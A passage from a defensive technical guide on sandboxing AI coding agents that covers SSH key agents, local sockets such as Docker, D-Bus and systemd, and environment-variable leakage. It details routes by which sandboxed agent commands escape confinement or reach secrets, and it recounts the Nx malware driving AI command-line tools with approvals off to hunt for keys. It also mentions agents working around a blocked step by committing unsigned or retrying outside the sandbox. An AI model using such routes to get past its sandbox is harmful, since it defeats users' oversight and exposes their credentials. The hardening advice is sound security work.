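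If the developer in the earlier example had limited the key to the code-hosting site, the malicious package could not have used it to log in to the production server. The package could still have pushed harmful code to the site, because the restriction doesn't limit which local programs can use the key. A developer's key usually works for every repository on the site that the developer can change.

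Restricting a key to certain destinations also has limits when the user forwards the key agent. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-add* manual, an attacker with access to the forwarded socket can forward it again to other machines and use the key from there, though only to log in to permitted destinations. Miller therefore advises thinking of each restriction as delegating the key to a host, which makes the restricted key only slightly more trustworthy than that host.

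Keys with destination restrictions cannot sign Git commits, because the data in a commit does not identify a server. Someone who signs commits with SSH therefore needs a second key. The user's computer must also know each server's host key in advance, and forwarding requires newer software on the remote machines. Before version 10.3, a bug could also make logins fail if the key agent held a certificate (a public key that an organisation has signed) with restrictions on its use (OpenSSH, 2026).

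#### Confirmation for each use

ssh-agent can show a dialog each time a program wants to use a key. This prevents silent use, and nothing gets signed while the user is away. But the user has little basis for deciding. Miller wrote in January 2022 that the dialog could not show which server the login was for or whether the request came through another machine. An attacker who knew when the user was likely to connect somewhere could send a request at that moment, and the user would probably approve it. Miller expected later versions to show more about the route.

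An AI agent makes it harder to decide whether to approve a dialog. Someone working alone could be suspicious of a dialog that appeared when they hadn't started a login. If an AI agent fetches and pushes code all day, unexpected dialogs become normal. A developer who asked for a push can't tell from such a dialog whether the request comes from Git or from the install script of a package the AI agent just added. Refusing may break the task, so people will tend to approve. Miller's criticism is based on the dialog's contents rather than a test with users, but users couldn't find the missing information by reading the dialog more carefully.

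On an X11 desktop, a command that can connect to the display may even be able to approve the request itself.

#### Hardware keys that need a touch

A hardware security key is a small device that stores the private key and can require the user to touch it before each signature. This is safer than a dialog because software cannot imitate the touch. The user still has to work out which program requested the signature, and Miller considers touch only slightly harder to abuse. One touch also authorises a whole login, during which a program may run many commands on the server.

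People can also miss the request to touch the key. Apache Magpie reports that a signature fails if nobody touches the key for about 15 seconds, and provides an on-screen window that appears when the key is waiting. From version 10.5, `ssh` tries hardware keys that need no touch before those that do. Requiring a touch on one key therefore adds little protection if the same server accepts another key that needs no touch.

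ssh-agent has a separate safeguard for hardware keys that people also use to sign in to websites. By default it refuses requests that look like website logins, so forwarding the key agent does not also give the remote machine access to those accounts.

Confirmation and touch both work better if the AI agent has no legitimate reason to use the key, because the user can then refuse every request they did not start.

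### Where the socket is

ssh-agent used to create its socket in `/tmp`, the shared directory for temporary files. Many sandboxes give commands access to `/tmp` because compilers and tests need it, and this could let them use the key agent too. In version 10.1, released on 6 October 2025, OpenSSH (2025) moved the sockets to `~/.ssh/agent`, so that programs with limited file access that includes `/tmp` "do not ambiently have the ability to use keys". The sockets that OpenSSH creates for forwarding moved as well.

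This helps sandboxes that hide the user's `.ssh` folder, but an unsandboxed command can still find the socket through `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`.

The change does not affect the many desktops that use another key agent or start ssh-agent in their own way. On macOS, the service manager starts ssh-agent and by default puts the socket in a temporary directory, according to Apache Magpie. GNOME Keyring, which stores passwords and keys on many Linux desktops, has its socket in a directory for the user's running programs, and gpg-agent often does too. Bitwarden and 1Password have their own key agents. GNOME Keyring and the macOS Keychain can also remember a key's passphrase, so a key may be available even if the user has not typed its passphrase that day.

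An administrator who wants to block key agents must therefore find out which ones are running. Removing `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` from a command's environment is not enough, because Miller's specification also lets programs look for a key agent in a default location.

### What fails when a sandbox blocks the key agent

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the commands Claude Code runs can reach the key agent unless the user turns on the sandbox or blocks the socket another way. On Linux, the filter that blocks Unix sockets is optional, so a user who turns on the sandbox without the filter may hide the key files but leave the key agent within reach.

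If the sandbox blocks the key agent, signed commits, pushes over SSH and logins to servers can fail. The error messages are often misleading. Apache Magpie lists some that suggest the key agent isn't running, the server has rejected the key, or the private key doesn't exist.

Restoring access is easier on a Mac, where the user can permit a single socket by letting commands both read its path and connect to it. On Linux, the filter blocks Unix sockets without checking their paths, so the user has to either permit all of them or run the command outside the sandbox. To sign commits with an SSH key, commands must also be able to read the public key file, which the sandbox may hide along with the rest of the `.ssh` folder. Apache Magpie recommends permitting only that file, which is not secret.

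Even with all these permissions, a push over SSH may fail because Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy that SSH often cannot use. A user could therefore expose the key agent and gain only the ability to sign commits. Pushing over HTTPS works through the proxy.

AI agents sometimes work around the failure themselves. In *Agent Sandbox no access to ssh agent* (2025), a Cursor user who kept keys in Bitwarden reported that the AI agent had to make its commits without signatures. The user considered this a bug and wanted Cursor to forward the socket. Leaving a commit unsigned is arguably more honest, since the developer did not sign it, but a project that requires signatures will reject the commit.

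Unless strict sandbox mode is on, Claude Code may instead retry the command outside the sandbox, where the command can use the key agent freely. Anthropic notes that a permission rule allowing a command also approves this retry. If a user has allowed all Git commands to avoid repeated prompts, Claude Code may therefore sign commits with the user's key without asking.

### Alternatives to the user's own key

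A deploy key is an SSH key that a code-hosting site accepts for a single repository, and the user can often make it read-only. Misuse can damage only that repository and anything built from it. The user has to create a key for each repository, and these keys often don't expire. Keeping the deploy key in its own key agent stops commands from copying it, provided that the sandbox permits that key agent's socket and blocks the others.

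In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee uses a GitHub access token with chosen permissions instead of giving the AI agent an SSH key for logging in. Git then connects over HTTPS, which also suits sandboxes with a proxy. But commands in the sandbox may be able to read the token and send it elsewhere, which they cannot do with a key that stays in a key agent.

An organisation can issue short-lived certificates for logging in to servers, each listing the accounts it is valid for. If a certificate is valid for an hour, a thief who copies both it and its private key can start new logins only during that hour. Setting an expiry time in ssh-agent doesn't provide this protection, because ssh-agent deletes only its own copy of the key. OpenSSH 10.1 and later also remove a certificate from ssh-agent about five minutes after it expires. The organisation has to run a service that issues certificates and configure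 its servers to accept them, which is a lot of work for one developer but reasonable for a company with many AI agents.

The simplest option is to give the AI agent no key. Docker describes a setup where the agent edits files in a separate working copy but cannot commit them. The user reviews the changes on the host, then commits and pushes them, so the signature comes from someone who has had a chance to read the code. This takes a few minutes per task and suits people who are at their desks anyway. An agent that has to publish changes unattended needs a deploy key or a limited token, preferably with a rule on the code-hosting site requiring a person to approve changes to the main branch.

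Before committing on the host, the user should check that the AI agent has not changed the project's Git settings or hooks, because Git can run programs named there with the user's full permissions.

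## Which other local services will act for an agent?

A key agent is one of many background programs that take requests from the user's other programs through Unix sockets. Some of the others can do far more than sign, such as return saved passwords or start programs outside the sandbox. If a command run by an AI agent can reach one of these programs, it may get around the sandbox without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

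### Why limits on the caller do not bind the service

When a command connects to a Unix socket that has a file path, the kernel checks the permissions on that path. After that, it mostly just passes messages between the command and the service. If the service responds by opening a file or starting a program, the kernel checks the service's rights, because the service is the process making the request. Namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock rules apply to the sandboxed command and its children. A program that the service starts is the service's child, so it doesn't inherit the command's restrictions.

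On Linux, a service can check who is asking by looking up the user ID and process ID at the other end of the socket. But most services that work for a single user check only the user ID, and an agent's command has the same user ID as the user's text editor.

Making the filesystem read-only does not stop a sandboxed command from sending messages through a socket. Linux still allows this because it doesn't alter any stored file. Codex's Linux sandbox starts from a read-only view of the whole disk, according to OpenAI, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly everything by default, so both need another way to keep commands away from sockets.

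### The Docker socket

Developers use Docker to run databases, test environments and builds in containers. The `docker` command sends requests through a socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`, to a background service called the Docker daemon. The daemon carries out these requests and normally runs as root on Linux. Root and members of the `docker` group can connect to the socket, and many developers join the group to avoid typing `sudo`. Docker's installation guide warns that membership gives a user root-level privileges.

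Access to the daemon is powerful because a request to start a container can include folders from the host, which the daemon opens with its own rights. On a Mac, the daemon runs inside a virtual machine and is not root on macOS itself. But according to Apache Magpie, the default virtual machine for Podman, an alternative to Docker, can read and write everything under `/Users`, and Docker Desktop's access is at least as broad. Both therefore expose the user's own files.

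Docker once let users pass the host's Docker socket into its experimental sandboxes for AI agents. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that this lets the agent control every container on the host and potentially escape the sandbox, and advises doing it only with fully trusted code. Few projects meet that condition, because an agent may install a stranger's package at any time.

Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing the ones a project needs, such as `docker compose`, as exceptions that run outside it. It also warns that `docker compose` follows a file in the project folder, which Claude can edit before running the command. The Apache Magpie project considers both this exception and allowing access to the Docker socket unacceptable, because either one gives the agent unrestricted access to the host through the Docker daemon. Its configuration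 checker rejects any entry that allows an ordinary Docker or Podman socket.

Magpie's stricter position is better for an agent that works unattended. A user who reads the file before approving each command has some protection, but a permission rule that allows the command removes the approval prompt.

In July 2026, Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported that Pillar Security, a security company, had found that all three coding agents could reach a privileged container service from inside their sandboxes. Cursor fixed the problem in version 3.0.0, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*. It is less clear what OpenAI changed in Codex or what Google changed in Gemini CLI. Techzine calls the problem resolved but gives no fixed version for either tool, so people who use them on a machine with Docker should check which sockets a sandboxed command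 can reach.

### The session bus, the keyring and the service manager

Programs on a Linux desktop send each other requests through a message system called D-Bus. Each user has a session bus, a background program that listens on a Unix socket and relays messages between the user's programs. This is how a media key can pause a music player, or an application can have the desktop show a notification.

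The session bus accepts connections from processes with the user's ID, and its standard configuration lets any connected program send a message to any service. A separate system bus connects programs to services that run as root, and its rules are stricter. Many of those services ask for an administrator's password before making a sensitive change.

#### The password keyring

GNOME Keyring can serve as a key agent, and it also stores passwords for other programs, such as those for mail accounts and shared folders. It usually unlocks when the user logs in. A program can then request a password over the session bus, and the keyring returns the password itself. A command can therefore send the password to another computer, which it could not do with a key held in ssh-agent.

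Someone reported this as a vulnerability in 2018 (CVE-2018-19358). GNOME disputed the report because, in its security model, untrusted applications must not have access to the session bus. That position is reasonable if every untrusted program runs in a sandbox such as Flatpak's. But an agent started from a terminal has access to the session bus by default, so someone has to remove that access.

Programs reach the Mac's Keychain through Mach services, a macOS message system that Seatbelt can restrict, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks the ones commands would need. According to Apache Magpie, GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, therefore can't read its login token from the Keychain, so it sends its request without one and GitHub rejects it. Anthropic and Magpie both suggest running `gh` outside the sandbox, where it has the user's stored login and full file access. The Keychain's protection then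 depends on which `gh` commands the permission rules allow.

#### The user's service manager

On most Linux distributions, systemd starts and supervises background services. One copy runs as root for the whole machine, and each logged-in user has another that runs with that user's rights. The user's copy can start programs on request, which is useful for scheduled backups and desktop applications. The new program is a child of systemd, so it runs outside any sandbox around the program that requested it. Apple Events can have a similar effect on macOS.

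Bubblewrap's documentation warns that anything a developer makes visible in the sandbox may offer a way out. Its example is a D-Bus socket, which a sandboxed program can use to execute commands through systemd. Hiding only the session bus may not be enough, because the user's service manager also listens on its own socket. It is safer to hide the whole directory that holds the session's sockets, normally `/run/user/<user ID>`, and few compilers or tests need anything in it.

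### Windows programs from WSL2

WSL2, the second version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux in a lightweight virtual machine on a Windows computer. A user can start Windows programs from the Linux shell, for example to open a folder in File Explorer or edit Linux files in a Windows editor.

Anthropic explains that when a Linux process in WSL launches a Windows program, WSL passes the launch to Windows over a Unix socket. According to Microsoft's documentation, the program runs as the active Windows user. The Linux sandbox can't control the program because it runs on the Windows kernel. Linux processes can normally launch Windows programs this way without further permission.

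The link matters for agents because Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2 to get its sandbox. Whether the sandbox separates commands from Windows depends on its Unix socket filter, an optional component on WSL2 as on Linux. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to start PowerShell on the Windows side.

A user who does not need to run Windows programs from Linux can turn this ability off in WSL's configuration file, `wsl.conf`. This also stops unsandboxed commands from starting Windows programs, though they may still be able to change Windows files through the drives WSL makes available.

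### How sandboxes filter sockets

On macOS, Seatbelt can allow or refuse a connection based on the socket's path, so the user can permit a test database and leave Docker blocked.

Seccomp on Linux cannot make this distinction. A program first asks the kernel for a socket of a certain type, and later gives the path to connect to. A seccomp filter can check the type but, as with TIOCLINUX, it cannot read the path, because that is in the program's memory. A sandbox that relies on seccomp alone must therefore block every new Unix socket or none. Blocking them all also stops harmless programs that use sockets between their own parts. The filter has no effect on sockets that were already open when it started, so the agent program has to close them before then.

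A sandbox developer can instead leave the socket out of the filesystem available to the command. Bubblewrap makes this simple when the developer starts with an empty filesystem and adds only what the task needs. It is harder when the developer starts with the whole disk, because they have to identify every socket to hide, and software installed later may add another. Linux's abstract sockets have no path to hide, but running the command in a separate network namespace blocks access to them.

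A filtering proxy gives the finest control, and Flatpak uses one for D-Bus. A sandboxed application connects to a small program outside the sandbox instead of to the real session bus, and that program forwards only the messages that the application's permissions cover. By default, the application can register its own name on the bus and use the portals, but little else. Developers can permit more services by name, and the proxy can also restrict which functions of a service the application may call.

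The proxy's protection still depends on which services its list allows. An application with permission to talk to the keyring service can ask for other programs' passwords, and one with permission to use Flatpak's development service can run commands on the host. Flatpak's documentation advises against opening the entire session bus except for development tools. Code editors are the most common users of this exception because they need the host's compilers. An agent running inside such an editor may be able to use the same access to escape the sandbox.

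### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the local tool servers and hooks that run outside it can use any socket the user can.

With the sandbox on, Claude Code on macOS blocks Unix sockets except those the user lists by path. On Linux and WSL2 it ignores that list, according to brewpirate's *Network & Proxy*, a copy of the settings reference. Users on those systems can only block all new sockets or allow them all. Blocking is the default, but it works only if the seccomp filter is present.

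It's easy to overlook that the filter is missing, because the sandbox still starts and restricts files and network traffic. Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel shows a "Dependencies" tab when the filter is missing. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting when a required component is absent, but that setting probably doesn't apply to the filter, because Anthropic classes it as optional.

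The settings that come with a downloaded project are also worth reading, because they can include socket permissions. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores these permissions if the organisation has made the sandbox mandatory. Individual users have this protection only if they set it up.

By default, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox without network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Permissions* says local services are also blocked until the user allows them. If the user turns on network access, an optional proxy can restrict where commands connect, and it allows only the Unix sockets the user has listed.

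That proxy is off by default. If a user turns on the network without it, commands get unrestricted outbound access and the socket list has no effect. OpenAI's *network proxy* marks the list as working only on macOS, the same limitation as Claude Code's. On Linux, Codex blocks commands from creating Unix sockets once the proxy is running.

OpenAI calls socket access "a local escape hatch for tools such as Docker", recommends using it sparingly, and gives the Docker socket as its example of an allowed entry. Anthropic warns that allowing the same socket "effectively grants access to the host system", which is relevant to anyone copying OpenAI's example.

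### A test suite that needs the database

The web development company makandra faced the all-or-nothing choice on Linux. Its developers wanted Claude Code to run their applications' tests, which need a PostgreSQL database. The database ran on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands could not reach it through `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself, because on Linux each sandboxed command has its own `localhost`.

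PostgreSQL also accepts connections through a Unix socket. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox* (September 2026) therefore tells developers to allow all Unix sockets, and acknowledges that this makes every socket on the system available. The company considers the risk acceptable because, without the database, Claude Code can't do its job properly or has to run outside the sandbox more often.

The argument has some force, because a sandbox that developers keep leaving protects less than a looser one they stay in, and makandra describes the sandbox as guardrails, "not a jail". File rules still stop a careless command from deleting another project. But a malicious package in the test suite can use any socket that the developer can use. This gives it access to the keyring on most Linux desktops and, if the developer belongs to the `docker` group, to a service running as root.

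A sandboxed command can reach servers that it started itself, so a test script can start a temporary database on a network port and shut it down afterwards. This takes some work to set up and slows each test run, but it needs no opening in the sandbox. It also keeps the agent away from the developer's usual database, which may contain copies of customer records.

Apache Magpie also allows all sockets on Linux in some cases, but only with rules that hide the dangerous ones. The weakness is that these rules must cover every dangerous socket.

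For tools that can't work in the sandbox, Anthropic suggests running a single script outside it, with a prompt to the user each time. The prompt is useful only if the user reads the script, since Claude may have edited it.

On a Mac, the user can give a sandboxed command access to just the database's socket. Allowing `localhost` instead is worse, because that setting covers every port. Anthropic warns that a service on one of those ports that requires no login, such as a debugger, can act for the command outside the sandbox.

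### Safer access to containers

Some projects need containers, and their developers want an agent to be able to use them without controlling the host. Apache Magpie provides a container gateway that filters requests to Docker and Podman, roughly as Flatpak's proxy does for D-Bus. The gateway runs outside the sandbox and holds the only connection to the real service. Commands connect to the gateway, which checks each request against a policy. It refuses to mount folders that aren't permitted, such as the user's `.ssh` folder, and refuses access to other projects' containers.

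The gateway refuses Docker's newer build system, BuildKit, because it cannot inspect the continuous stream that BuildKit uses to communicate. It also refuses tools that pass the container socket into a container of their own. The development environment of Apache Airflow, a large open-source project, depends on both. When the gateway refuses a request, Magpie requires the agent to stop and tell the user instead of looking for another route. On Linux, commands can reach the gateway only if the user allows all Unix sockets, so the sandbox's file rules have to hide the real container service and all others of that kind.

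A simpler precaution is to run Docker or Podman in rootless mode, under the user's ordinary account. A process that appears to be root inside a rootless container has only the user's rights outside it, so mounting a system folder gives it no more access than the user already had. This protects the operating system and other people's accounts.

A rootless service can still open the user's private keys, browser data and startup files, which an agent's sandbox is mainly meant to protect. A sandboxed command that reaches a rootless socket has therefore left the sandbox, though without becoming root. Magpie's gateway also puts its checks in front of rootless Podman on Linux.

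Rootless Docker also has practical drawbacks. It lacks some networking and security features, and it depends on user namespaces, which recent versions of Ubuntu restrict for ordinary programs, so an administrator may have to make an exception.

The folders that the container service can mount matter more than whether it runs as root. On a Mac, where containers run in a virtual machine, the user can limit which folders the virtual machine shares with macOS. If it shares only the project folder, a command that gains full control of the container service still can't directly open the user's other files.

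## What do inherited environment variables reveal and control?

An agent's commands normally start with a copy of the environment variables in the user's session. Some of these variables hold secrets, such as passwords, which a command can read even if a sandbox blocks every local socket. Others determine which programs run, what code they load and how they reach the network. Codex and Claude Code can both remove variables before a command starts, but by default they pass on most or all of them.

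### How variables spread

When one program starts another, it gives the kernel a list of names and values, which the kernel copies into the new process's memory. Most programs pass on their entire list. A token that a developer added to a shell startup file two years ago therefore goes from the shell to the agent, then to the test runner, and then to any script the test runner starts.

Variables travel only from parent to child. A command can change its own copy, but this has no effect on the user's shell.

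A background process keeps the variables it started with, so a copy of a password or any other variable can long outlast the task that needed it. Anthropic describes a harmless case involving a variable that Claude Code sets to mark sessions started inside another Claude Code session. If one of Claude Code's commands starts `screen`, a program that keeps terminals running in the background, everything the user later opens there inherits the variable, and Claude Code may mistake a new session for a nested one.

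On Linux, a user's processes can also read the environment variables that the user's other processes started with. The kernel exposes them in `/proc`, a directory of information about running processes, after a permission check similar to the one it applies to debuggers. Deleting a variable inside a running program does not reliably remove it from this record. Giving a command a clean environment is therefore not enough to hide the agent program's variables if the command can still see that program's process.

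A sandbox can prevent this by giving commands a separate process list and a new `/proc`. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for containers, where setting up a new `/proc` may fail. Anthropic warns that this mode exposes process information and recommends it only if the container provides enough isolation.

Environment variables can also end up in files, since crash reports and build logs often include them. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that Codex speeds up repeated commands with shell snapshots, which save API keys to disk in plain text. Someone who removes a key from the environment may still have to look for saved copies.

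### Variables that hold secrets

Developers put secrets in environment variables because doing so keeps passwords out of source code and almost every programming language can read the variables. Automated build services and cloud tools also rely on this method.

A program that receives such a variable can copy the secret, which it could not do with a key in ssh-agent.

The agent program may add its own secrets. Claude Code gives hooks and shell commands a token for the current session, which a script can use to prove that its messages to the session's socket come from that session.

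#### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, on the npm package registry. Installing one ran a script that copied all the environment variables and collected GitHub and npm tokens. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and prompted it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other valuable files. The script then uploaded what it had collected to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

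GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. The security company Wiz reported more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

These figures cover everything the malware took, so they don't show how much the AI tools contributed. Copying the environment required no AI. The tools were useful for searching files. The install script ran with the victim's rights and existing login, so the tools did too.

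The Nx script would have been dangerous even on a machine without AI tools. But agents install packages often, sometimes without anyone reading the list first. If an agent installs packages in a sandbox with few environment variables and no access to the user's private files, a script like this has much less to steal.

### Variables that change what programs do

`PATH` lists the directories where a shell looks for programs. If two of them contain a program called `python`, the shell runs the one in the directory listed first. `EDITOR` names the text editor that Git and other tools open when they need the user to write something. Python and Node.js have variables that make them load extra code.

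On Linux, the dynamic loader finds the shared libraries a program needs. Some environment variables make it search other directories first or load an additional library. Developers use them to test a new version of a library or to trace a fault. Code loaded this way runs inside the program and can read its memory, so these variables can be used to defeat Wayland's protection of typed text.

#### Why the loader protects only some programs

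Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with root's rights no matter who starts them. If the loader applied the user's variables in such a program, any user could run their own code as root. To prevent this, the kernel marks these programs when they start, and the loader ignores the dangerous variables or loads only libraries from trusted system directories. By default, `sudo` also runs commands in a mostly new environment.

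The loader does not restrict an ordinary program in this way, because whoever set the variable could already run code with the same rights. macOS is somewhat stricter. Its system programs ignore these variables, and so do applications that use Apple's hardened runtime, unless their developer has asked for an exception.

The reasoning for ordinary programs fails if a sandboxed command can influence the variables of a program outside the sandbox. A command cannot change its parent's variables, so it would have to write a file that an unsandboxed program reads later, such as a shell startup file or a project file from which a tool loads variables automatically. Placing a program in a directory listed in `PATH` has a similar effect.

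Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to shell startup files in the project folder, and Anthropic warns against giving commands write access to directories in `PATH`. But an example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* gives Codex's commands write access to the `shims` directory of pyenv, a tool for switching between versions of Python. pyenv normally puts this directory near the start of `PATH`, so a sandboxed command could replace the `python` that the user later runs from an ordinary terminal. Anyone who copies the example should leave out the `shims` line unless the agent has to manage Python versions.

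#### Variables in commands and project settings

A command can also set a variable for just one program. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code normally runs sandboxed commands without a permission prompt, but a command that begins by setting a variable goes through the usual permission rules. Anthropic says this is because the variable can change which program runs. A rule that allows such a command has to include the variable.

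A downloaded project may contain settings files meant to set variables for the agent program itself. Claude Code ignores some of these variables, including one that would log the entire conversation. Codex similarly ignores project settings that would change the model provider's address, a change that could send the user's credentials to someone else.

Environment variables do not have to be trustworthy if something else restricts what a command can do. Claude Code sets variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to direct commands to its network proxy. A malicious command can delete these variables, but it still cannot bypass the proxy because the operating system blocks its other routes to the network.

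### How Codex chooses which variables to pass on

Codex builds the environment for each command from a setting called `shell_environment_policy`, in this order:

1. It takes a starting set, which can be all of the user's variables, a small "core" group that includes `PATH` and `HOME`, or nothing.
2. If the name filter is on, it removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN anywhere in their names.
3. It removes any others that match the user's exclusions, such as everything beginning with `AWS_`.
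4. It adds the variables that the user has set explicitly, replacing any inherited ones with the same names.
5. If the user has supplied an allowlist, it removes every variable that is not on it.

Matching is case-insensitive at each of these steps. The name filter and the exclusions don't affect variables the user sets explicitly, because Codex adds those later, but their names must still be on the allowlist.

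In the last two steps above, Codex sets explicit values and then applies the allowlist. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) reverses these steps, and an example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* seems to be written for that order too. The example sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, but its allowlist contains only `PATH` and `HOME`, so Codex adds `MY_FLAG` and then removes it.

#### From a minimal environment to a full one

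Until May 2025, Codex passed all its environment variables to the commands it ran, including the `OPENAI_API_KEY` it used to reach OpenAI's models. In *introduce support for shell_environment_policy*, Bolin (2025) considered this a poor default for OpenAI's tool. The change made the core group of variables the starting set and turned on the name filter. Bolin warned that the new configuration was "not battle-tested".

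Eleven weeks later, Bolin changed the starting set to the full environment but left the name filter on. He explained that the minimal default had been "too clever". Users could control the variables themselves through the environment in which they started Codex.

The minimal default had probably broken commands that needed other variables, which is a real drawback. Bolin was also right that a careful user can start Codex from a clean environment. But this requires knowing which secrets the session contains. The people most at risk have forgotten about a token in a startup file, and the change left them with only the name filter.

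#### The defaults today

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains what each part of the policy does but doesn't give the defaults. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that, by default, the policy starts with the full environment and the name filter is on.

OpenAI's *示例配置*, another edition of the same file with Chinese headings and English comments, also gives the full environment as the default. Unlike the earlier edition, it says that Codex skips the name filter unless the user turns it on. It is clearly the later edition, because it calls the older lists of exclusions and inclusions "legacy". It does not explain whether OpenAI changed Codex's behavior or corrected a mistake in the description.

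Other websites are out of date. In July 2026, for example, Vaughan still described the filter as automatic. Users should assume that Codex passes on every variable by default, and set the policy explicitly if they want something else.

The name of the setting `ignore_default_excludes` makes mistakes likely, because `false` turns the filter on. OpenAI's sample shows it as `false`, so someone who copies that part of the file gets the filter even though it is now off by default.

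A user can check the result by asking Codex to list the names of the variables its commands receive. The list should leave out the values, because Codex sends the output to the model.

### A filter and an allowlist compared

Suppose a developer's session contains eight variables, four of which hold secrets. The table shows which ones a command receives with the name filter on, and with an allowlist of `PATH` and `HOME`, the example allowlist in OpenAI's *Config basics*.

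| Variable | Purpose | With the name filter | With the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Where to look for programs | Kept | Kept |
| `HOME` | The user's home folder | Kept | Kept |
| `EDITOR` | Which text editor to open | Kept | Removed |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | Where to find the key agent | Kept | Removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Access to GitHub | Removed | Removed |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Access to Amazon's cloud | Removed | Removed |
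| `DATABASE_URL` | A database's address, often with its password | Kept | Removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | A PostgreSQL password | Kept | Removed |

The filter removes two of the four secrets. It misses both database passwords because nothing in their names matches. It can also remove harmless variables such as `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, which controls how a text-processing library uses the processor but has "TOKEN" in its name.

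The user can add exclusions. Vaughan recommends a list that includes `DATABASE_URL`, `PGPASSWORD` and any name containing "PASSWORD", which would exclude all four secrets here. But the user has to extend the list whenever a project introduces a secret with an unexpected name, and nobody gets a warning if the list misses one.

Patterns are also easy to misread. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference*, which documents a tool for running programs in a sandbox, gives `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` as an example match for `*_SECRET`, but that pattern, read literally, covers only names that end in `_SECRET`. Another of Assay's patterns may catch the variable, but a user who copied only this one would leave the key exposed.

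An allowlist's mistakes are easier to notice than a denylist's, because a secret that a denylist misses causes no error. If a test needs `DATABASE_URL` and the allowlist omits it, the test stops with an error, and the developer can decide what to provide. In Codex, the developer could set `DATABASE_URL` to the address of a temporary test database and add the name to the allowlist.

Assay rates its pattern filter as medium security and its strict mode as high, and recommends strict mode for untrusted code. Bernstein, a tool that starts coding agents from several companies, uses an allowlist by default. It passes on a basic group of variables and those the agent needs, such as the Anthropic API key for Claude Code. Bernstein withholds `DATABASE_URL` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` unless the user adds them to the list. The agent still receives its own API key and might pass it on to the commands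 it runs.

An allowlist is worth the occasional failed test for an agent that installs packages or reads material from strangers. OpenAI also advises starting from nothing or from the core group. An agent has little use for an interactive editor, so losing `EDITOR` hardly matters.

#### What trimming the environment leaves exposed

Removing a variable does not remove other copies of the secret. Amazon's command-line tool can read its keys from a file in the home folder, and many projects keep passwords in a file called `.env`. A command that can read these files can get the secrets without the variables. OpenAI's sample includes a rule that blocks `.env` files in the project, which is a sensible addition to any allowlist.

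By default, Codex may run a command in a login shell, which can restore variables that the policy removed. The shell first reads the user's startup files, and if one of them sets a token, the command may receive it. OpenAI describes turning off login shells as optional hardening. A better long-term solution is to take secrets out of startup files and supply each one only to the command that needs it.

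### Removing variables in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox lets the user list credentials to protect, including both files and variables. If a variable's entry is set to `deny`, the sandbox removes that variable before each command starts. The list has no built-in entries, so commands still receive any variable that nobody has listed. In the example above, the user would have to list all four secrets.

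A settings file can add `deny` entries but can't remove one that another file added, so a downloaded project's settings can tighten the protection but not loosen it.

These entries apply only to sandboxed shell commands. Hooks and local tool servers need a different setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which removes credentials from every process Claude Code starts. According to Anthropic, it identifies credentials by the variable's name or value, so it can catch some secrets whose names don't indicate what they are. While this setting is on, Claude Code also does not allow the sandbox's file restrictions to be turned off.

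The scrub setting leaves GitHub tokens in place by design. Anthropic's GitHub integration turns the setting on automatically if a project lets people without write access start Claude, and those jobs probably need a GitHub token. A developer can withhold the token from sandboxed commands by also adding a `deny` entry for it.

Another option, `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV`, limits each local tool server to a basic environment and the variables in that server's own configuration. Without it, a server that only looks up documentation may inherit the user's cloud credentials.

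### Using a token without seeing it

Removing a token stops the agent from doing anything that requires it. Claude Code's `mask` setting is for commands that must use a token but don't need to read its value. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token in requests to approved servers.

Suppose the user has masked `GH_TOKEN`, another variable for GitHub access, and approved only GitHub's API server as a destination:

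1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and starts the command with the placeholder in `GH_TOKEN`.
2. The command prepares a request to GitHub that contains the placeholder, and sends it to the sandbox's proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the sandbox allows connections to this server, then decrypts the request.
4. It finds the placeholder, confirms that this token may go to this server, and inserts the real value.
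5. It encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which sees an ordinary login.

A malicious package that prints its environment variables or sends them to an attacker reveals only the placeholder, which is useless outside the session. The model does not see the real token either, even if a command prints the whole environment.

#### What masking needs

The proxy has to read encrypted requests, which it can do only if the user turns on an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`. Without it, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails. The failed login exposes nothing, and Claude Code's diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, can identify the cause.

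The server must also be on the sandbox's list of allowed domains. The user can give each token a shorter list of its own. Otherwise, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed domain. This is risky when the sandbox allows many domains, because one of them may let an attacker read the requests it receives. Naming the exact server for each token avoids this risk.

A project's settings cannot turn on masking, because a hostile project could then choose where the proxy sends the user's token. Claude Code accepts masking entries only from the user, the organisation's managed settings or the command that starts Claude Code. If any settings file lists the same variable under `deny`, Claude Code removes the variable instead of masking it.

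#### Where masking fails

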